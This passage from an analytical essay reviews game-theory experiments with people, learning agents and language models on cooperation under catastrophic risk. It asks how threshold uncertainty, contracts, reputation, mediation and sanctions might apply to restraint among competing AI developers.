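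This advice transfers badly to catastrophic AI risk. In the model, each group's disaster harms only its own members, and other groups survive to be copied. An AI catastrophe in one country could reach the rest, so a careful group would not be safe. The population in the model also learns only after many groups fail, so it depends on resets, as in Harvest.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

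In the games so far, players knew how much they had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. Students in groups of ten could buy chips for their group, and each chip paid every member €0.05. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

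With a threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and all ten did when the threshold stayed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group bought enough to be safe. Groups facing the uncertain threshold proposed more chips than the others (about 166 on average) but bought about half as many (77).

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is certain and the group is just reaching it, one missing chip costs each member €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the risk of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the usual €0.05 return, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the ten members together. Buying it is therefore a loss for the buyer but a gain for the group, so uncertainty turns the game from a stag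 hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

With a range of w chips, a €1 chip is worth buying only if 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1, or w is no more than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 paper tested ranges on both sides of this line:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to be safe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
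| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

A slightly wider range destroyed cooperation, as the formula predicts. Conversely, Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is certain, the threat of catastrophe enforces an agreement, so no inspector or court has to punish defectors.

Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six people in a ten-round game much like Huynh's. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and a warning halfway through the game narrowed that range.

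| What groups knew | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 per member. A warning about AI would probably be less precise and might leave less time to act.

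### Language models that contribute whatever the risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five language models. In the main test, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Average at risks of 0.1 and 0.9 | Games that reached the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
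| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, although the best plan for the group is to contribute nothing when the risk is below one half. Strong risk aversion could explain this at a risk of 0.1, but it cannot explain why four of the models still contributed at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent.

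When asked separately which plan paid more, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered, most contributed much less at zero risk. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from a low contribution at a risk of 0.1 (7.7 units) to an equal share at 0.9 (20.1 units).

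The groups of Qwen models failed for a different reason. Each member contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds, and then almost all contributed nothing in the last. They stopped just as often when the group needed the money as when it did not, so this was not strategic free-riding. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when a Qwen model replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, the two groups that failed with a known threshold each did so because one person contributed far less than they had pledged.

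If a group plans to contribute exactly the target amount, one default makes it fail. If six members each keep their word with probability 95%, all six do so only 74% of the time. A plan that could survive one failure would succeed 97% of the time. In Huynh's game, a margin of 2 units would cover one missing last payment. But the margin needs its own enforcement, because any member who notices it can keep 2 units without harming anyone, and the group fails if two members do so.

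Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, it was usually Qwen, which contributed least. At a risk of 0.9, groups of models selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed many groups, Gemini spread at moderate and high risk. Frontier AI developers look more like the single group, where copying the most successful member favors whoever contributes least.

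These were fairly small, cheap models playing one game, and stronger ones may act differently. Still, AI agents that cooperate in a test may be splitting things equally out of habit, in which case we would learn little from their success about how they respond to danger.

### Which mechanisms can work before the first disaster?

Most of the mechanisms have one form that responds to conduct and another that has to wait for harm:

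| Mechanism | Can act before any loss | Has to wait for losses or many trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties for breaking a precaution | Policing that starts after a collapse, as in Harvest |
| Shared standards | A written code | Norms learned from watching violations |
| Reputation | Findings of inspectors | Customers who learn from accidents |
| Inequity aversion | A levy that rises with a company's lead | None |
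| Influence | A pause that rivals can see | Learning whose warnings to believe |
| Contracts | Deposits and payments for unsafe conduct | Damages after an accident |

*Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014) gives some support to acting early. In its model, when people perceive a high risk, sanctions can be mild and local institutions can impose them without a global authority. But the paper also finds that the perception of risk matters more than anything else, so early sanctions still depend on people believing in a danger they have not experienced. It also finds that uncertainty about the threshold undermines coordination.

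Learning by imitation is the least suitable method because it can spread careless practices before they cause a disaster. If a practice has a 5% chance of causing disaster each time, a developer that uses it ten times has about a 60% chance of avoiding one. Its rivals then see that it moved faster and suffered no harm.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

The p in the collective-risk dilemma is the chance of catastrophe if precautions fall short. When leaders of AI developers give a probability of catastrophe, they usually mean the overall chance, which also depends on whether precautions will fall short. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that precautions will fall short, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, would put the overall risk at 10%. So would someone who is certain that precautions will fall short but thinks the chance of catastrophe is then only 10%. In Huynh's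 game, only the first person would have a reason to contribute an equal share.

Players can cooperate even if they disagree about p. A player who believes the risk is pᵢ will contribute up to 40pᵢ, so six players can reach the target if their beliefs average at least one half. Suppose three believe it is 0.9 and three believe it is 0.2. The worried players could contribute 34 each and the sceptics 6 each, and nobody would expect to gain by changing their contribution. But the worried players would keep only 6 units each while the sceptics kept 34, so everyone has a reason to sound sceptical. In AI, the most worried developers would have to slow down the most, and might lose their influence over the technology.

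Cooperation also depends on agents' attitudes to loss. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022), agents face different risks and value wealth logarithmically, so large losses weigh heavily. An agent asked to contribute half its wealth to avoid losing 90% of it prefers joint success to joint failure once its risk of that loss exceeds 0.30. The threshold would be 0.56 if the agent cared only about average wealth. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models agents that pay to learn the risk and contribute only if it reaches their own tolerance level. Two AI developers with different tolerances could likewise accept the same test results and disagree about whether to stop.

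Uncertainty about the threshold is probably the greater obstacle. Developers do not know which capability makes a loss of control likely, or how much safety work would prevent it. OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capability without specifying where the first one should be. The uncertainty looks more like a range of 100 to 200 chips than one of 145 to 155, and better evaluations may not narrow it enough.

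The risk may also have no threshold. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows that the feasibility of cooperation depends strongly on how risk falls as contributions rise. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), each defector multiplies the group's chance of survival by the same factor. If that factor is 0.9, one careless developer among five creates a 10% risk and five create a 41% risk. If all five are careless and one becomes careful, the risk falls by less than 7 percentage points, so a developer's incentive to be careful is weakest when all the others are careless.

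Instead of locating the threshold, governments could choose a line themselves and attach a penalty to crossing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, if the group aims for 200, a student who skips the ten expensive chips saves €10, loses €0.50 in returns and adds a 10% risk of losing €15, for a net gain of €8. A guaranteed penalty of slightly more than €8 for every member if the group fell short of 200 would make full contributions an equilibrium, even though nobody knew the real threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar measures for climate change, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the line could be a required set of tests or a maximum pace. Someone would have to inspect and enforce it, because crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster.

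## What simulated agents can show about companies and states

A government that attached a penalty to crossing a line would be relying partly on experiments in which students bought chips for a few euros. Much of the evidence for the other mechanisms comes from software agents picking apples. How far anyone should rely on such evidence depends on what they infer from it:

- A prediction: the mechanism worked in the game, so it will work among developers, perhaps to a similar degree.
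- A proof of possibility: selfish agents cooperated under these rules, so selfishness alone does not rule out cooperation.
- A list of conditions: cooperation failed when researchers took away one part of the setup, so anyone who copies the mechanism should check that they have that part.

Simulated agents can predict what companies will do only if they resemble companies in every way that affects the result. One genuine success is enough to show that a mechanism can work. Using simulations to list the conditions under which it works requires less resemblance than prediction does, but the mechanism must work for the same reason in the simulation and among companies.

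### Are learning agents good models of organisations?

The main argument for using simulated agents is that they don't need to be clever. Managers rarely calculate equilibria. They try things, keep what works and drop what doesn't, and trial-and-error learning is a crude version of this. Simulated agents have also had some success in predicting how people behave. In McKee and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, making players identifiable raised returns for both agents and people, but by about three times as much for agents, so the agents predicted the direction of the effect better than its size.

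One objection is that the designer chooses the agents' goals. A formula made McKee's agents give weight to their standing, and no such formula governs a company. Designers also tune the settings. Jaques and colleagues, for example, used a random search to find the settings under which influence agents did best. If each of 20 settings has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A tuned result can still prove that something is possible if it recurs in fresh runs, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what companies will do, because nobody can tune a company beforehand.

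Results can also depend on the learning algorithm. Contracts in Cleanup worked much better once Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two stages, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents kept their gains only if their classifiers stopped learning. The rules of the game were the same in each comparison, so these are partly findings about algorithms, and companies do not learn by either method.

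### Cooperation with strangers

Agents that train together for millions of steps can come to depend on one another's habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for cooperation among learning agents, warns that researchers can mistake this for progress, and that such cooperation is brittle and unlikely to work in the real world. Its tests therefore put trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Du and colleagues explain that to do well there, an agent has to cooperate with willing partners, resist those who would exploit it, and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. It can learn this only if its training partners are varied enough.

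*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao et al., 2025) analysed a contest based on these tests. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round had 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries were better cooperators. The winner used a policy written by hand for particular environments. An average score can hide weak cooperation. If half the scenarios require no cooperation, an agent that scores 1.0 in those and 0.4 in the rest averages 0.7, and beats one that scores 0.6 everywhere.

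Language models can at least read a description of an unfamiliar situation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which language-model agents haggled over prices, organised workers and negotiated with strangers. Some negotiated moderately well, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. An agreement to slow AI development would depend heavily on persuasion and enforcement, though models have improved a great deal since the contest.

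New companies enter an AI developer race and governments change, so participants must repeatedly deal with newcomers they have no history with. Cooperation among agents that were trained together is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of how companies and states will behave.

### Six language models and four kinds of mechanism

A learning agent usually has to be built for one mechanism, which makes it hard to compare mechanisms fairly. A language model can play under any rules that can be described to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this flexibility to test six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. Each was told to maximize its own points.

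The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return) and the traveler's dilemma (two players name prices, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense). Tewolde and colleagues added one mechanism at a time:

- Repetition. The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
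- Reputation. Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation. A player can hand its move to a mediator, which acts according to a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts. Players can agree on payments tied to conduct, as in the orchard.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. The orchard experiments did not test this, because researchers chose which conduct a contract would reward or penalize.

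In the table, 0 is the welfare of a group in which everyone defects and 1 that of a group in which everyone cooperates fully:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
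| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain. The models also earned quite unequal amounts under contracts, which the average doesn't show. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

### Why selection helped

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common. This represents users switching to whichever model serves them best. With no mechanism, this selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and welfare fell. Selection brought welfare close to the maximum when the simulation included repetition, mediation or contracts.

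In this prisoner's dilemma, the same selection process can eliminate cooperators when the game is played once and spread them when it is repeated. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. In a single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so cooperators die out. If the game instead lasts five rounds on average, two players who start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move expect 10 each. Against a constant defector, a copier expects 4 and the defector 7, and two defectors expect 5 each. Copiers therefore earn more on average than defectors once they make up over a quarter of the population, and they spread from there.

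Selection spreads whatever behavior the rules reward. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, selection within a single group usually favored the model that contributed least. Customers and investors may have a similar effect on AI developers by moving money to the most successful. If careless developers do better under present rules, waiting for competition to fix the problem would make it worse, and a cooperation mechanism would have to be introduced while some careful developers remained. The simulation is a poor guide to how fast this would happen, because there are few leading developers and they are not replaced many times over, as simulated agents are.

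### Why equal theory gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But universal defection is still an equilibrium in the dilemmas they study, so the theorem shows that cooperation is stable if players reach it but does not establish that they will.

Contracts made cooperation easier to reach because players needed to know less about one another. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the models usually recognised it, voted for it and then accepted it. Mediation did slightly worse at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate their moves to the mediator.

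Reputation required much more guesswork. The models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of decisions made under this mechanism. Models other than Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so many players had a bad record from the start. Later, players defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. The models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all. Giving them more history worsened the results.

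This weakness may be peculiar to language models. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more when generosity was indirect than when they dealt with the same partner, and the human groups McKee studied cooperated more when members could see each other's contributions. More generally, an arrangement seems more robust if a careful party does well whatever its rivals are thinking. CoopEval achieves this through payments that nobody can refuse to make, but AI developers don't have anything like that yet.

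### Punishment that made things worse

In a classic experiment, groups of four people receive 20 tokens each round and can put any of them into a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every member for each token in it. Without punishment, contributions fall to about 3 tokens by the last of ten rounds. If members can give up one token to make someone else lose three, final contributions are about 15. The threat is strong enough to explain this, because a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 compared with contributing them, and the others can cancel that gain by spending four tokens on punishment.

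*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* repeats the experiment with six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5. Punishment lowered final contributions in all of them, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish those who gave most. A member already loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, and being punished for it adds to the loss. People sometimes punish generous members too, often in revenge, but the models were not retaliating, since some did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and its group gained nothing either.

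These results are limited because the models are old and mostly small, and the program counted any reply it could not read as no punishment. The models also kept contributing 8 to 16 tokens without punishment, so there was less of a collapse in contributions to reverse than among people.

Simpler agents did better because their programmer decided whom they would punish. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated fishers who follow fixed rules and fine only those who exceed a group limit. When the researchers switched the fines off after 15 steps, cooperation faded and the fish ran out sooner. The two studies suggest that the power to punish does little for a group that can't direct it at the right conduct.

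### Language models that make their own rules

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the rule-followers with language models, which could punish one another, learn from the more successful fishers, and propose and vote on a norm in plain words. The models didn't receive a formula for their payoffs. Runs lasted up to 50 rounds. Without voting or learning from others, groups survived for 16 rounds on average. With voting alone, they survived for 27 rounds, or 38 if they had started with selfish norms. Learning from others alone brought the average to only about 18 rounds, because agents sometimes copied whoever had just caught the most.

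The choice of model also mattered a great deal. When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually ended near round 30. Some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms caught so little that members starved.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write binding laws as computer code. The simulation tested each proposal and showed the agents its effects, then enforced the proposals they voted for. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This increase is encouraging but could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.21).

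In the harshest setting, the fishery eventually yields 28 units a round and five agents need 35, so only four could live on it indefinitely. The agents drafted laws to expel a member, but they almost never passed one that named the member to be expelled. Only 2.5% of groups finished the game without starvation. A starting reserve of 100 units raised this to 27.5%, nearly always with all five members still present. The reserve could cover the shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted, but the agents still had to pass a law to share it out.

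Rehm also had models vote on several versions of a fixed law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview showed which member it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Most voters who saw the full code could describe the removal, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. AI developers might likewise accept a limit more readily before anyone knows which company it will stop. But the size of the effect probably won't carry over, because in a related test the models' willingness to remove themselves rose from 2.5% to 91% when one sentence was added.

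### How people played the race game

The two-company race is closer to the real problem than a fishery is. Fernández Domingos and Han had about 340 people play it in pairs online, with a maximum setback risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play Safe more often at 0.9 than at 0.6, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

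The evolutionary model did not predict how people played. Pham and colleagues report that at its main settings it gives 98% Unsafe moves at a risk of 0.6 and 2% at 0.9. People made Unsafe moves 56% of the time in the first five rounds across all three risk levels, with no significant difference between the two higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model closer to the data by making its players much more erratic, but a model adjusted after the fact describes people's behaviour rather than predicting it.

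The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more later. Being behind seemed to make people less careful, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included their first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.11 without it).

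The claim in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these analyses were exploratory and do not isolate cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. The copying still matters because it means one careless move can spread, and reliable news of a rival's restraint might help.

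### How language models played it

Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. The table gives results for four of them. The last column comes from a statistical model that predicts each player's next move. It shows the share of those predictions that depended on the rival's last move.

| Player | Unsafe moves, first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
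|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

The three Gemini models played Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but hardly responded to its rival, so a match in averages can be a coincidence. Claude Opus 5's average of 43% is also misleading, because it played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. Both copies did this, so their moves matched without either having to respond to the other.

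People also played in much more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. A simulated industry made of copies of one model would therefore lack the mixture of cautious and reckless players that makes real races hard to stabilise.

Some models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues tested this separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model than most of the seven:

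| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A model like this can explain the rules and still fail to identify who is ahead. The seven models did not take the same test, and the stronger ones would surely do better. But sensitivity to wording is a problem even for strong models. Telling a model that its chief executive was a risk-taker, rather than very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to how often they chose Unsafe.

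Adding competitors did not have the effect the race models predict either. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The trials were small, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so the results are weak evidence against the prediction.

### Which claims about developers can this evidence support?

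Experiments with simulated agents give good support to the claim that rivals can cooperate without becoming altruists. Selfish learning agents cooperated when they could make binding payments, and language models told to maximize their own points cooperated under several of the mechanisms in CoopEval. These results count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible under any rules. They do not show that developers would adopt such rules, because in nearly all these experiments the researchers had already put the mechanism in place.

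The evidence can also show what a mechanism needs. For example, sanctions need a shared target, and this seems to hold for learning agents, language models and people. But agreement between results can mislead if they share an assumption. Binding payments work in a mathematical proof, among learning agents and among language models, but in all three cases the payment is automatic. These results are therefore no evidence about whether a court could collect from a company that had just won the race.

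Rankings of mechanisms deserve less confidence. Contracts beat reputation among six language models, but companies with long memories and no way to enforce a contract might well find that reputation works better. Failures also transfer poorly. Language models punished the wrong members, but we can't infer that regulators will, since regulators have written rules and can hear appeals.

Numerical results transfer least well from simulated agents to companies and states. For example, the fines calculated for the race game assume a prize of 100 and players who respond only to payoffs, but people in the same game barely responded to a large change in risk. Such calculations can show that a fine must rise as detection gets worse, but a regulator can't use them to set the amount.

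The experiments with language models would become more direct evidence if companies let AI agents negotiate or monitor agreements for them, because the experiments test agents of this kind. Sensitivity to wording would then be a practical danger, since two agents could read the same agreement and act differently because their instructions differed by one sentence.

Adding the mechanisms to the race game itself would test them better. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest trying transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, none of which their participants had. Researchers could randomly assign these to pairs of players and publish their predictions first. The players would still be individuals at a computer, without shareholders or armies, so the most informative evidence may come from what a real developer does the first time that following a rule would mean losing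 the lead.
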